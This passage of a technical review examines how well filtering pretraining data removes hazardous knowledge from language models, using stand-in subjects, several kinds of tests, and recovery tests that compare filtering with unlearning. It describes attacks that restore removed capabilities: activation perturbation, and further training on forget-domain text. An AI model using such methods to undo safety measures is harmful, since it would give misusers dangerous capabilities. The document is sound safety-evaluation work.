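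Overlap can also hide the effect of an accurate filter. In a preliminary experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 26 million parameters on children's stories and removed topics such as alien encounters and deadlines. The filter missed nothing, because every story had a topic label. On average, the filtered models still predicted stories on the missing topics as well as the unfiltered model had after 78% of its training. Stories about aliens presumably share most of their language with other children's stories, so the models could learn that language from the stories that remained.

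Hazardous biology probably overlaps with useful subjects more than Spanish does with English. Roland and colleagues note that knowledge used to make vaccines is also relevant to biological weapons, and that perhaps no method can separate capabilities that overlap too much. In this respect, medicine and biology are better stand-ins for hazardous knowledge than Spanish is. A test on Spanish can show whether a filter works when the boundary is clear, but not whether a developer can draw a good boundary around a hazard.

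Rathi and Radford could base their definition of medicine on the exams, so their filter targeted the topics that the tests covered. No exam covers everything that could help someone make a weapon, so a developer would have to decide what to remove without knowing which omissions matter. Their labels also came from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A developer training one of the most capable models in the world may have no better model to label its data.

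#### Facts and skills

Making a weapon would require a person to plan and carry out many steps and correct mistakes, but most stand-in experiments measure knowledge of facts or the ability to predict specialist text. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a similar limitation in their filter. Ideally it would remove the tokens that most improve a dangerous capability, but their classifier finds tokens about medicine. A passage that teaches a useful way of reasoning might contribute to the capability without mentioning medicine.

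The problem is clearer in cybersecurity. Roland and colleagues removed papers on security, networks and operating systems, but kept ordinary program code in most common languages. A model trained on the remaining data would know less of the research literature but could still have much of the programming skill needed to attack a computer system. If it predicts security papers less well, that is therefore weak evidence that it would be worse at hacking.

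Even a subject close to the hazard can give a misleading average. One of Maiwald and colleagues' filters worsened the 3-billion-parameter model's predictions of viral sequences, and retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the damage among virus families with enough test sequences. The unfiltered models also predicted retroviruses best. Predictions generally worsened more for families that the unfiltered model predicted better, as one would expect if the model had less ability to lose on the others.

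The difference was just as marked when the 3-billion-parameter model ranked mutations by their effects. Its performance fell sharply for retroviruses but hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. The average drop across all viruses would be a poor guide for someone mainly concerned about influenza. Researchers should therefore report results for each part of a subject, along with the unfiltered model's score on that part.

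#### When a stand-in is good evidence

Stand-ins are most useful for comparing ways of filtering. The same difficulties affect two filters that target the same subject in models of the same size, so the filters' ranking is more likely to carry over to a hazardous subject than the exact size of either effect. Harmless subjects also make the work easier to check. Rathi and Radford could publish their filtered models' answers to medical questions, and other researchers can repeat the experiments without handling dangerous material.

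The approach also has some direct support. Filtering reduced performance on medicine, Wikipedia biology, specialist papers and viral proteins, and O'Brien and colleagues found that it reduced much larger models' performance on questions about hazardous biology. These results make it unlikely that filtering works only because of something peculiar to medicine.

Still, which of two filters works better could depend on the subject. Rathi and Radford found medical tokens in about 77% of documents, often in small numbers, so removing whole documents either left many of those tokens in or deleted a lot of harmless text. If most hazardous knowledge is in a small number of specialist papers, removing those papers might work nearly as well as removing tokens.

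The main objection to stand-ins is that researchers choose them because small models can learn them. A hazardous subject may be rarer and harder, so success with medicine doesn't show that a small model has learned enough about the hazardous subject for a test to detect the removal of that knowledge. It also doesn't show how much a large model would learn from the text that a filter misses.

A researcher can reduce this uncertainty by making the stand-in more like the hazard. For example, they could reduce the medical text to 0.25% of the corpus and see whether the filters still rank in the same order. They could also remove a subject that overlaps more with the retained data, or test a task with several steps. If the ranking changes in any of these experiments, the researcher needs to test the filters directly on the hazard, in a model large enough to have learned it.

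## Choosing a measurement: questions, answer probabilities and text loss

A small model can learn a subject and still be too weak for the test a researcher chooses. Multiple-choice exams need fairly large models, because the model has to handle the exam format as well as know the subject. Cloze tests are simpler because they compare the probabilities a model gives to each answer without listing the options in the prompt. Free-response questions remove the chance of a lucky guess, but the model must be able to write. Text loss, the average prediction error on a body of text, works on models of any size, but it is the measurement least like anything a person would do with the knowledge.

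### Multiple-choice questions

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to read the options, match each one to its letter, decide which is right and produce that letter. A small model may have learned the fact and still fail at one of the other steps.

Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on 122,000 general multiple-choice examples before testing them on medicine. This training raised accuracy on similar held-out questions from 23% to 66%. Most of the examples were reading-comprehension questions, which come with a passage containing the answer, so much of the gain probably came from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Without this training, the models would probably have scored near chance on medicine too, regardless of how much medicine they knew.

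Practice questions can also teach a model the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues ran the keyword part of their filter over the extra practice questions before training their filtered model on them.

Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests a way to separate a model's knowledge from its ability to handle the question format. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and tested each model with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract, so they could handle the format and use a fact once they had it. A researcher could run the same check on a small model. If the model can't answer even with the passage, its score without the passage is weak evidence of what it knows.

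### Guessing from the options

A model can also score well above 25% with no knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP-Bio questions right. Question writers often make the correct option longer by adding the details that make it strictly true.

Because of the longest-answer rule, the floor may be higher than random guessing. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full benchmark, 28 points above random guessing but only 7 points above the longest-answer rule. A perfect filter could leave a score anywhere between 25% and 46%, or higher if the model had picked up other tricks, so the headroom can't be worked out from the score and the number of options alone.

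To find the guessable questions, O'Brien and colleagues gave three large models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Because the models might have remembered the benchmark, the researchers chose Llama 3.3, whose reported training data ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP became public.

All three models guessed the same 405 questions correctly, almost a third of the benchmark. Removing them left the 868-question subset. The second repair was a cloze test of 1,076 questions, which the next part describes. The table shows how the unfiltered model and two filtered models scored before any further training. The strong filter deleted every document with at least two terms from the keyword list. The weak filter did the same for most of training, but in the last stage it used a classifier to decide which of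 those documents to delete.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions | 1,076 cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

Another table in the paper gives slightly different scores for the 868 questions, but none of them differs by more than 0.7 points.

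The strong filter's slight advantage on the full benchmark comes from the guessable questions. On the other 868, the weak filter has the lower score. Sampling error could explain both differences, but someone choosing between the filters on the full benchmark would still be basing the choice on the least reliable questions.

Discarding all 405 guessable questions probably also removed some real evidence of knowledge. Filtering lowered scores on these questions by 17 to 24 points, compared with about 9 points on the remaining questions. If models answered the guessable questions only by tricks such as picking the longest option, removing biology papers should have made little difference. More likely, some of these questions test knowledge too, because a model that knows biology can often recognise the one true statement among four, even without the question.

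The repair also left some clues in place, because O'Brien and colleagues discarded a question only if all three models guessed it. The published scores are enough to work out how well each model guessed on the remaining questions. Llama 3.3 got 54.7% of the original 1,273 questions right without seeing them, or 696. Subtracting the 405 discarded questions, all of which it guessed correctly, leaves 291 correct out of 868, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2.

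The filtered models scored 34% to 35% on those 868 questions. Measured from 25%, about half of the headroom remained after filtering. But a model as good at guessing as Llama 3.3 would score almost as high without reading the questions, so the filtered models' score is weak evidence that half of the knowledge remained. This doesn't prove that they knew nothing, because they were much smaller than Llama 3.3 and may have guessed less well.

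Question writers can try to prevent the problem. When O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write their 1,000 questions, they told it which letter should be correct and asked it not to make the correct answer the longest. But if Claude always followed the second instruction, a model could rule out the longest option, guess among the other three and score about 33%. It is safer to measure the floor by running the models under test on the options alone.

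### Cloze tests

In a cloze test, the researcher gives the model a question with one possible answer at a time and records the probability that the model assigns to each answer. The question counts as correct if the right answer scores highest. The model can't compare the options, because they never appear together, and it doesn't have to produce a letter.

Comparing the probabilities of whole answers would unfairly penalize longer ones, because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and each extra token makes that product smaller. Suppose a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, and a four-token answer has 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.10 and 0.06, so the short answer scores higher. O'Brien and colleagues corrected for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. The averages are −1.15 for the short answer and −0.70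 for the long one, so the long answer scores higher.

Some questions make no sense without their options, such as those whose answer is "All of the above" or those that ask which of the following is best. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 of these in WMDP-Bio, leaving 1,076 other questions.

Both filtered models scored within sampling error of 25% on this version. The cloze test suggested that little or none of the headroom was left, whereas the multiple-choice questions had suggested that about half was.

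Clues left in the 868 questions could explain this difference. The cloze test might also be too hard for weak knowledge to show, because recognising the right answer beside three wrong ones is easier than finding it probable on its own. Two other results favour the first explanation, but neither is conclusive.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the finished models by disturbing their internal activity while they answered questions, adjusting the disturbance until the models got a set of 32 practice questions right. The attack was surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' scores on other multiple-choice questions, but not on the cloze test. Tuning on 32 questions can't have taught the models much biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught them a general way of answering multiple-choice questions.

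The other result comes from deliberately false text. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that a model trained on wrong facts would be even less useful to an attacker than one trained on none. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers in two ways. One version replaced technical names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones. The other replaced the hazardous science with jumbled high-school biology about the parts of a cell. They mixed these texts into the data for the last stage of training.

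Filtered models trained on the false text often did better on the hazard tests than those trained without it. O'Brien and colleagues didn't expect this, since false papers shouldn't teach correct answers. They suggest that the text made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit clues in the tests. The text may also have taught some correct information, because the instructions for the first version told Claude to leave common knowledge unchanged. In either case, a higher score after training on biology-like text doesn't prove that a model has learned the hazardous facts.

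The test format can also change which safeguard looks better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes the forget domain. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more on the multiple-choice questions, while filtering lowered them slightly more on the cloze test.

Cloze tests have weaknesses too. A model may give an answer a high probability because the answer uses common words, or a low one because the model would have phrased the same idea differently. Cloze tests also leave less headroom once a model can handle multiple choice. The unfiltered model had 18 points of headroom on the 868 questions but only 11 on the cloze test. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 52.4% on the 868 questions, nine points above the unfiltered model, but both scored about 36% on the cloze test.

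A cloze test may be the only kind of exam worth trying on a model too small to handle lettered answer options. Researchers can learn more from the test if they record answer probabilities as well as correct answers. If the right answer's average log probability falls after filtering while those of the wrong answers stay the same, the model has probably lost some knowledge, even if it never ranked the right answer first. Rathi and Radford also ran cloze versions of their medical exams on the 1.8-billion-parameter models, without training them on the question format. The filtered models scored around chance, as they had on the ordinary versions.

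### Free answers

In a free-answer test, the model writes a response, which a person or another model grades. A model without the relevant knowledge should score close to zero, because it has no options to guess from. This lower floor makes it easier to see differences between filters that both remove most of the knowledge.

Suppose one filter leaves a model knowing 2% of the answers to 500 questions, and another leaves it knowing 8%. In a free-answer test, the scores are 2% and 8%, and the difference is more than four standard errors. In a four-option test, the models also guess a quarter of the questions they don't know, so they score 26.5% and 31%. The difference is now 4.5 points, or only about 1.6 standard errors, and the researcher would report no significant difference. (The example assumes that a model can write down every answer it would recognise, which is generous to the free-answer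 test.)

Rathi and Radford's results fit this pattern. Their document-filtered and token-filtered models both scored near chance on the two medical exams, but their free-form answers were easy to tell apart. The researchers trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on 460,000 example conversations, then asked them questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of medical questions that people commonly type into search engines.

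Claude Sonnet 4 gave each response a yes or no on whether it was factually correct, whether it attempted to be relevant to the question, and whether it was in fluent English. As a control, the researchers graded answers to 3,000 general instructions the same way, and the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one.

On the medical questions, token filtering did far more damage than document filtering, but the paper gives two sets of figures for it. In the main text, Rathi and Radford write that the token-filtered models were 4 times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model, and 10 times less correct. The caption to their chart gives a factor of 3 for relevance and coherence, and up to 20 for correctness. There were two kinds of token filtering, so the 10 and the 20 may describe different models, but that wouldn't explain why the caption has the smaller figure for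 relevance and coherence. Together, the figures support a drop in correctness by a factor of roughly 10 to 20, and in relevance and coherence by a factor of 3 or 4.

When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly attributed it to food contaminated with a particular bacterium. The document-filtered model also attributed it to food but named the wrong bacteria. One token-filtered model attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The other described botulism as a new kind of cell and then repeated the words "cell division" until the response ended. A multiple-choice exam would count all three filtered models as wrong, although the document-filtered one had clearly learned more than the others.

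Rathi and Radford told Claude to judge correctness on its own, so a true response could be graded correct without answering the question. For example, when asked whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected, one token-filtered model gave general advice about diet and exercise, much of which a grader could reasonably call correct. Counting only responses that were both correct and relevant would test knowledge more strictly.

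A filtered model that can no longer write normal sentences about medicine will get few facts right, but its low score may partly reflect lost vocabulary. The score also depends on the model's conversation training. Rathi and Radford found that training on a larger set of 1.1 million conversations made responses less coherent on both medical and general questions. A researcher comparing filters therefore has to give every model the same conversation training and check that the unfiltered model still writes well.

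Free answers don't solve the problem for very small models either. Rathi and Radford used them only at 1.8 billion parameters, and on questions that ordinary people ask. A model of that size would probably fail nearly all free-answer questions about advanced virology with or without a filter, so the floor would be 0% instead of 25%.

### Text loss

Text loss measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so it requires no questions. The researcher runs the model over the text and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and the text loss is the average over all tokens.

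Suppose a medical text contains the words "the nurse inserted the catheter". Just before the last word, the unfiltered model gives "catheter" a probability of 4%, and the filtered model gives it 1%. Both give "needle" 30%. If "catheter" and "needle" were options in a question, both models would wrongly choose "needle" and their scores would be the same. Text loss does show the fourfold drop in probability. The loss on "catheter" is −ln(0.04), or 3.22 nats, for the unfiltered model and −ln(0.01), or 4.61 nats, for the filtered one.

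If 5 of every 100 tokens differ in this way and the rest are equally predictable for both models, the average loss rises by 0.07 nats. A researcher can measure even this small rise precisely. If the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of about 0.2 nats across documents, the standard error of the average over 1,000 documents is 0.006 nats, about one eleventh of the rise.

This is why text loss responds at every model size. Training adjusts a model to reduce this loss, so a tiny model trained on medical text will predict such text a little better than one that wasn't, even if it hasn't learned any complete fact. Each token contributes to the loss, and a model doesn't have to pass a threshold before improvement shows.

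Text loss can also separate filters that would score the same on a question test. Maiwald and colleagues compared the narrowest and widest of their nested filters. At 650 million parameters, the narrow filter raised loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats and the wide one by 0.161. The wide filter had the larger effect at every size where they trained both, and the difference was far too large to be sampling error.

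#### Filters that act on loss directly

Text loss can exaggerate the effect of token filtering. In Rathi and Radford's first method, the model could read medical words during training but never practised predicting them. It could therefore have learned something about a disease from the context and still be bad at predicting its name, which is what text loss measures. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this gives token filtering an advantage on the measure, so they added questions and free answers at the largest model size.

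The choice of test text may add to the advantage. Rathi and Radford took articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and had Claude discard any that weren't medical. They then removed unrelated tokens with the same procedure they had used to label training data for their token filter. So they measured loss on the kinds of words the filter was designed to find. Both the filter and the measurement might miss a medical idea expressed in everyday language.

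At 1.8 billion parameters, the other tests support the main conclusion, since token filtering also did more damage than document filtering in free answers and on the licensing-exam questions. But the smaller models were compared only on text loss. For those models, it would be safer to also measure loss on text labelled another way, such as by source or by human readers.

A very high loss doesn't always mean that the knowledge is gone, either. Rathi and Radford applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on chosen text, to one of their unfiltered models. The model's loss on medical text rose to 10.73 nats. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary would produce a loss of about 11.5, so its predictions were little better than uniform guessing. But the loss dropped steeply after a few steps of further training,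 so removal tests also need a recovery test.

#### What an average can hide

An average loss doesn't show which tokens the model has become worse at predicting. The 0.07-nat rise in the example came from 5% of words becoming four times less likely, but the average would rise by the same amount if every word became about 7% less likely. The first pattern suggests that the model has lost medical vocabulary. The second might mean that it has become worse at predicting the style of scientific papers, as Roland and colleagues feared when they added general papers to all their training data.

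Comparing loss on several kinds of text can help to distinguish an effect on one subject from a general effect on academic prose. Besides medical text, Rathi and Radford measured loss on biology preprints and on papers about physics, mathematics, philosophy and other subjects. If filtering had mainly made the models worse at academic prose, loss should have risen on all three. A large rise on medicine with a small one on biology suggests that the effect is specific to medicine. For more detail, a researcher can report loss separately for technical terms and ordinary words.

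The topics on which the unfiltered model performed best can also dominate an average, as retroviruses did in the protein experiments. At 3 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues' unfiltered model had a loss of 1.05 nats on retroviruses and 1.64 on the next best family. A loss of 1.05 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among about three of the 20 common amino acids, and 1.64 to a choice among about five.

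Across virus families, the correlation between the unfiltered model's loss and the damage from the widest filter was about −0.5 at both 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Such a correlation can easily be an artefact, because a few sequences that happen to have low loss under the unfiltered model make the family's loss look low and its damage look large. To guard against this, Maiwald and colleagues measured the unfiltered model's loss on one half of each family's sequences and the damage on the other half.

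A small change on a little-known family may therefore just be another floor effect, hidden inside a significant overall result.

### When loss changes but ability does not

Maiwald and colleagues tested the same protein models in three ways, and the smallest model that showed a significant effect was different each time. Loss on viral proteins rose at every size, from 8 million parameters up. (The list of findings in their introduction starts at 35 million, but their results and conclusion include the smallest model too.)

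For the second test, Maiwald and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its internal activity to predict whether two amino acids far apart in the protein chain touch when the protein folds. In models with 150 million parameters or more, filtering reduced precision on viral proteins. The drop was 1.6 percentage points at 150 million, 1.7 at 650 million and 2.8 at 3 billion.

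The third test, described in the first section, was ranking mutations. Only the two largest models became significantly worse at it. Their correlation with laboratory results fell by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion.

Loss can change without affecting how a model ranks mutations, even though the model's probabilities determine both. To score a mutation, a researcher hides one amino acid and compares the model's probability for the mutated version with its probability for the original. Suppose the unfiltered model gives the original 50%, mutation A 10% and mutation B 5%, while the filtered model gives them 40%, 12% and 6%. The loss on the original rises from 0.69 to 0.92 nats, but both models rank A above B, so filtering doesn't change the ranking or how well it matches laboratory results.

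Abilities also differ in how much they depend on the removed data. At the two largest sizes, filtering worsened predictions of viral fitness (roughly, how well a virus functions and reproduces) more than predictions of protein stability. Maiwald and colleagues see this as a sign that what the models learn from other proteins carries over better to some tasks than to others. The physical rules that keep a protein stable are much the same in a virus as in a bacterium, so a model could learn many of them without seeing any viruses.

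Part of the difference between the tests may be statistical, because the loss figures come from 5,161 viral sequences and the mutation figures from only 31 sets of laboratory measurements. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model at each size for each data set. The results show that loss is the more sensitive measurement, but they don't establish that the smaller models' ability was unchanged.

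Even at 3 billion parameters, two virus families account for about three-quarters of the drop. The correlation fell by an average of 0.342 across the six sets of measurements for retroviruses, and by 0.294 across the three for flaviviruses, the family that includes dengue and Zika. Three sets are too few to be confident that the correlation for flaviviruses fell at all. The average drop across the other 22 sets was only about 0.04.

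A rise in loss is thus good evidence that a filter has changed what a model learned, weaker evidence that it has removed an ability, and even weaker evidence that it has made the model less dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues call all three of their measurements proxies and write that no benchmark yet connects such scores to biological risk for this kind of model.

### Which measurements to combine

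No single measurement is both sensitive enough for small models and close enough to the ability that matters. The best combination of measurements depends on what the unfiltered model can do. The sizes in the table are rough because they come from a few experiments that used different subjects and amounts of training.

| Size of the language model | Main measurements | Additional measurements |
|---|---|---|
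| Up to about 500 million parameters | Text loss on the forget domain and on neighbouring subjects, split by topic | Probabilities of the right and wrong answers in a cloze test |
| About 1 to 2 billion | Text loss and graded free answers on a common stand-in subject | Cloze accuracy, and multiple choice after practice with the format |
| About 7 billion | Multiple choice without the guessable questions, and cloze accuracy | Text loss, to compare filters that both leave scores at chance |

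At the smallest sizes, researchers have to rely mostly on text loss, so they should measure it on at least one body of text that the filter's own labels didn't help to select. Loss in nats is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers often convert it into the amount of training that would produce the same loss (see the section on trends across model sizes). Tests on the smallest models can help to rule out filters that barely change the loss on a subject the unfiltered model has clearly learned, but they can't show that a filter would stop a larger model from answering questions.

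At 1 to 2 billion parameters, the researcher can begin to check whether changes in loss match changes in ability. If loss rises and free answers get worse, as with Rathi and Radford's token filtering, the case for the filter is much stronger. If loss rises but free answers stay the same, the filter may have removed only vocabulary or style. Lower exam scores with no change in loss would be suspicious, because the filter may have deleted practice questions or instructions along with the subject, making the model worse at exams in general. A passage-reading test like the one by O'Brien and colleagues could check for this.

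For models of about 7 billion parameters, a researcher can test the hazardous subject itself, provided that the unfiltered model scores far enough above chance on each version of the test for a drop to show. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model did so on both versions, and scores fell clearly with both the strong and the weak filter. But the filtered models' cloze scores were too close to chance to show which filter was more thorough. Loss on hazardous papers that neither filtered model had seen would probably show the difference, since loss can keep rising after exam scores have fallen to chance.

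## Testing whether further training brings the knowledge back

A model can do badly on a subject because it never learned the material, or because something stops it from using what it learned. Test scores can't distinguish these cases. Rathi and Radford applied the unlearning method RMU to a model that had trained on all the medical text in the corpus, and afterwards the model could barely predict such text.

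In a recovery test, researchers train the model further on forget-domain text and measure how much training it takes to restore the missing performance. This should take little training if the knowledge is still in the parameters, and should take much longer if the model has to learn the subject from the new text.

The way RMU works may explain why hidden knowledge can return so quickly. Rathi and Radford used it to change parameters in only three neighbouring layers of a 32-layer model. The other 29 layers kept whatever medical knowledge they had learned, so further training mainly had to repair the three changed layers. A model trained on filtered data has no such intact layers.

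For open-weight models, the amount of training needed is also a practical measure of how much protection the filter gives.

### How the test works

Before starting, the researcher chooses the training text, the checkpoints at which to score the model, and the target, which is normally the unfiltered model's score on the same test. The researcher can then train until the model reaches the target and report how many tokens or how much compute that took, or stop after a fixed amount of training and report how far the model's score still is from the target. Stopping after a fixed amount takes less compute, but it doesn't show how long recovery takes if the model hasn't reached the target by then.

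A model that has gone through unlearning after training makes a good positive control, because its training data contained the subject. If even that model recovers slowly, the test may be unable to detect hidden knowledge.

The further training also needs to be tuned separately for each model. Rathi and Radford did this, keeping the settings that reached the target in the fewest steps. If every model used the same settings, a filter might look durable only because those settings worked poorly for the filtered model.

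### Filtering compared with unlearning

Shilov and colleagues ran the test on their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models, using equal amounts of biology and other text. The model treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology to predict biology text as well as the unfiltered model. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million. The strictly filtered model needed 92 million, as did a model trained with gradient masking, their method of confining knowledge of a subject to parameters that the developer later deletes.

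The original training data held about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The filtered models needed almost two-thirds of that amount, and the RMU model needed less than a tenth. The filtered models seem to have learned most of the subject from scratch, helped by their knowledge of English and related subjects.

Slow recovery can also mean that a model is worse at everything. The gradient-masked model did slightly worse than the filtered models on general text, so Shilov and colleagues also ran the test on filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when those models were equally weak. Late in further training, the gradient-masked model behaved like the weakly filtered one, so its small advantage over the weak filter may have come from general weakness.

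Rathi and Radford found a wider range of results with medicine. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model reached the target first, although it started furthest behind. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens. The model that could read medical tokens but never practised predicting them needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with placeholders instead of medical tokens needed 13 times as many. (Elsewhere the paper puts the largest advantage at 10 times.)

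The two token filters differed more than fourfold, probably because the model that received medical words as input had learned something about them from context. A recovery test can detect such learning even when text loss does not, because the model needs less further training to predict the words well.

The document filter's factor of 1.5 is much smaller than the sevenfold difference that Shilov and colleagues found. The filter left medical tokens in many of the documents it kept, so the model had already learned a fair amount of medicine from them. The model's quick recovery is better evidence of an incomplete filter than of hidden knowledge.

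O'Brien and colleagues tested whether hazardous biology knowledge would return in their 6.9-billion-parameter models by training them further on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Maiwald and colleagues cite 305 million tokens as the amount needed to restore the lost performance, but that is the largest amount O'Brien and colleagues tested, so it doesn't show how much training recovery takes.

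Training the same models on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but the models protected by circuit breaking soon did well on it again. General encyclopedia articles could hardly have taught them specialised virology, so the circuit-broken models must have known it already. This is a cleaner test for hidden knowledge than training on the forget domain, where a model can also improve by learning the material for the first time.

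Roland and colleagues trained every model further on the same small sample of each removed subject, 512 sequences or about 0.5 million tokens, and used the checkpoint with the lowest loss. At 800 million parameters, this training reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on text about the removed subjects as uncertain as possible. The filtered models recovered much less. The sample represents someone with little data, and Roland and colleagues expect more text to partly restore even the filtered models' performance.

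Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered protein models on the viral proteins that the filter had removed. The slowest recovery, at 3 billion parameters, took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations), which they estimate would cost 47 to 79 dollars in processor time. Restoring a filtered model's knowledge can therefore take many times longer than restoring an unlearned model's and still be cheap.

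| Study | Model size | Filtered models | Models with safeguards added after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Resisted up to 305 million tokens | Resisted less than a tenth as much |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Recovered after 85 or 92 million tokens | Recovered after 13 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Needed 1.5 to 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model | Recovered first |
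| Roland and colleagues | 800 million | Recovered much less from 0.5 million tokens | Mostly recovered from 0.5 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Recovered after 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | No comparison |

### How the floor returns

A recovery test is informative only if the unfiltered model scores clearly higher than the filtered model before further training. If the unfiltered model barely learned the subject, the filtered model starts near the unfiltered model's score and matches it almost immediately, however thorough the filter was. Someone who looked only at the recovery time would conclude that the filter had failed or that the knowledge had merely been hidden.

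In the smallest protein models, for example, the widest filter raised average loss on viral proteins by only about 0.007 nats at 8 million parameters and 0.020 at 35 million, compared with 0.26 at 3 billion. Both small models had caught up by the first checkpoint, after 131 million tokens, so Maiwald and colleagues could report only an upper bound of 0.04 exaFLOPs on the compute this took. The true figure might be a small fraction of that, and we could learn almost nothing about the filter from it because the models had so little to recover.

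Maiwald and colleagues reported that models with 150 million parameters or fewer needed less than 0.15 exaFLOPs of further training to recover the ability to rank mutations. But filtering had caused no significant drop at those sizes on their main set of laboratory measurements, so here too there may have been no lost ability to restore.

Quick recovery can have different causes even within one model. The 650-million-parameter model caught up by the first checkpoint on proteins from both influenza A and most other viruses that infect humans. Filtering out all viral proteins had raised its loss on influenza A by just 0.008 nats, so it had almost nothing to recover there. The same filter had raised its loss on the other viruses by 0.361 nats, which means the model relearned those proteins very quickly.

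A third group, made up mostly of viruses that infect bacteria, lost only 0.029 nats but took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs to recover, at least seven times as much as either of the others. The recovery runs started from models with a slightly wider filter, which also removed close relatives of viral proteins. The compute needed for recovery therefore isn't a substitute for the size of the gap, so a report should give both.

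On a multiple-choice test, a model near the floor can reach the target by luck. Suppose the target is the unfiltered model's score of 26.5% on 868 questions, or 230 correct answers. A model that only guesses will do at least as well about 16% of the time. If its guesses at each checkpoint were independent, it would have a more than 80% chance of reaching the target at least once in ten checkpoints. Real guesses change less than that between checkpoints, so the risk is smaller, but it is still a reason to require the model to stay at the target for several checkpoints. If the unfiltered model scored 43%, a guessing model would have almost no chance of matching it.

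### Finer checkpoints

Maiwald and colleagues scored most models every 500 steps, so each recovery time is a range between the last checkpoint below the target and the first one at or above it. They had only four checkpoints for the 3-billion-parameter model, which recovered somewhere between steps 3,000 and 5,000, so its estimate is wide, from 14 to 24 exaFLOPs.

Widely spaced checkpoints can hide the difference the test is meant to find. If Shilov and colleagues had first scored their models after 131 million tokens, the unlearned model and all the filtered ones would already have recovered, and the researchers would have missed the sevenfold difference between them.

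Even the sevenfold figure is approximate. Shilov and colleagues give recovery times of 50 steps for the unlearned model, 325 for the weakly filtered one and 350 for the strictly filtered one, all multiples of 25. If they scored the models every 25 steps, the unlearned model recovered between steps 25 and 50 and the strictly filtered one between steps 325 and 350, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 6.5 to 14. The weak and strict filters would be only one checkpoint apart, too close to rank.

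A better schedule doubles the step number at each checkpoint, with checkpoints at steps 10, 20, 40 and so on. Ten checkpoints spaced this way reach step 5,120, about as far as ten spaced 500 steps apart, with the same amount of scoring. After the first checkpoint, the researcher can place the recovery time within a factor of two, whether the model recovers in 30 steps or 3,000.

### Giving the unfiltered model the same training

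Further training on the forget domain would usually improve the unfiltered model too. If recovery is measured against that model's original score, part of the apparent recovery is improvement that is unrelated to the filter.

Maiwald and colleagues found that, at 650 million parameters, filtering lowered the precision of contact predictions on viral proteins by 1.70 percentage points. After further training on viral proteins, the filtered model was 1.87 points more precise than the original unfiltered model. About half of the improvement from further training therefore went beyond recovering the precision lost to filtering.

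The control is to train the unfiltered model on the same text for the same number of steps, then compare the two models at each checkpoint. Maiwald and colleagues made this comparison in a separate experiment with 3-billion-parameter models. They trained both models on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, then tested how well each ranked mutations in viral proteins. The filtered model's average correlation with the laboratory results rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model.

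But the unfiltered model also improved, and the filtered model was still 0.091 behind it. The published figures imply that the gap was about 0.116 at the start, so further training closed only about a fifth of it. Most of the filtered model's apparent recovery was improvement that both models shared.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested a model that had already recovered through training on viral proteins. After the same training on non-viral measurements, it finished within 0.003 of the unfiltered model. This is stronger evidence of full recovery than a single matching score, because the two models also responded alike to new training.

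The original target is still useful to someone worried about misuse, who wants to know how much training would restore the performance that the filter was supposed to prevent, regardless of why the model improves. The control instead tests whether the filtered model still lacks something that the unfiltered one has.

The control can also reveal a floor effect. If the unfiltered model improves a great deal after a little further training, it had learned only a small part of what it could have learned from the text, so the original target was too low for a fast recovery to mean much.

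Researchers should also score the retain domain during the test, because a model can regain one subject while getting worse at others. At 650 million parameters, Maiwald and colleagues found that loss on non-viral proteins had risen by 0.011 to 0.026 nats by the time performance on viral proteins recovered. That was more than filtering itself had raised it, but small compared with the viral gaps of about 0.4 nats that the same training closed.

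### Why two studies disagree about model size

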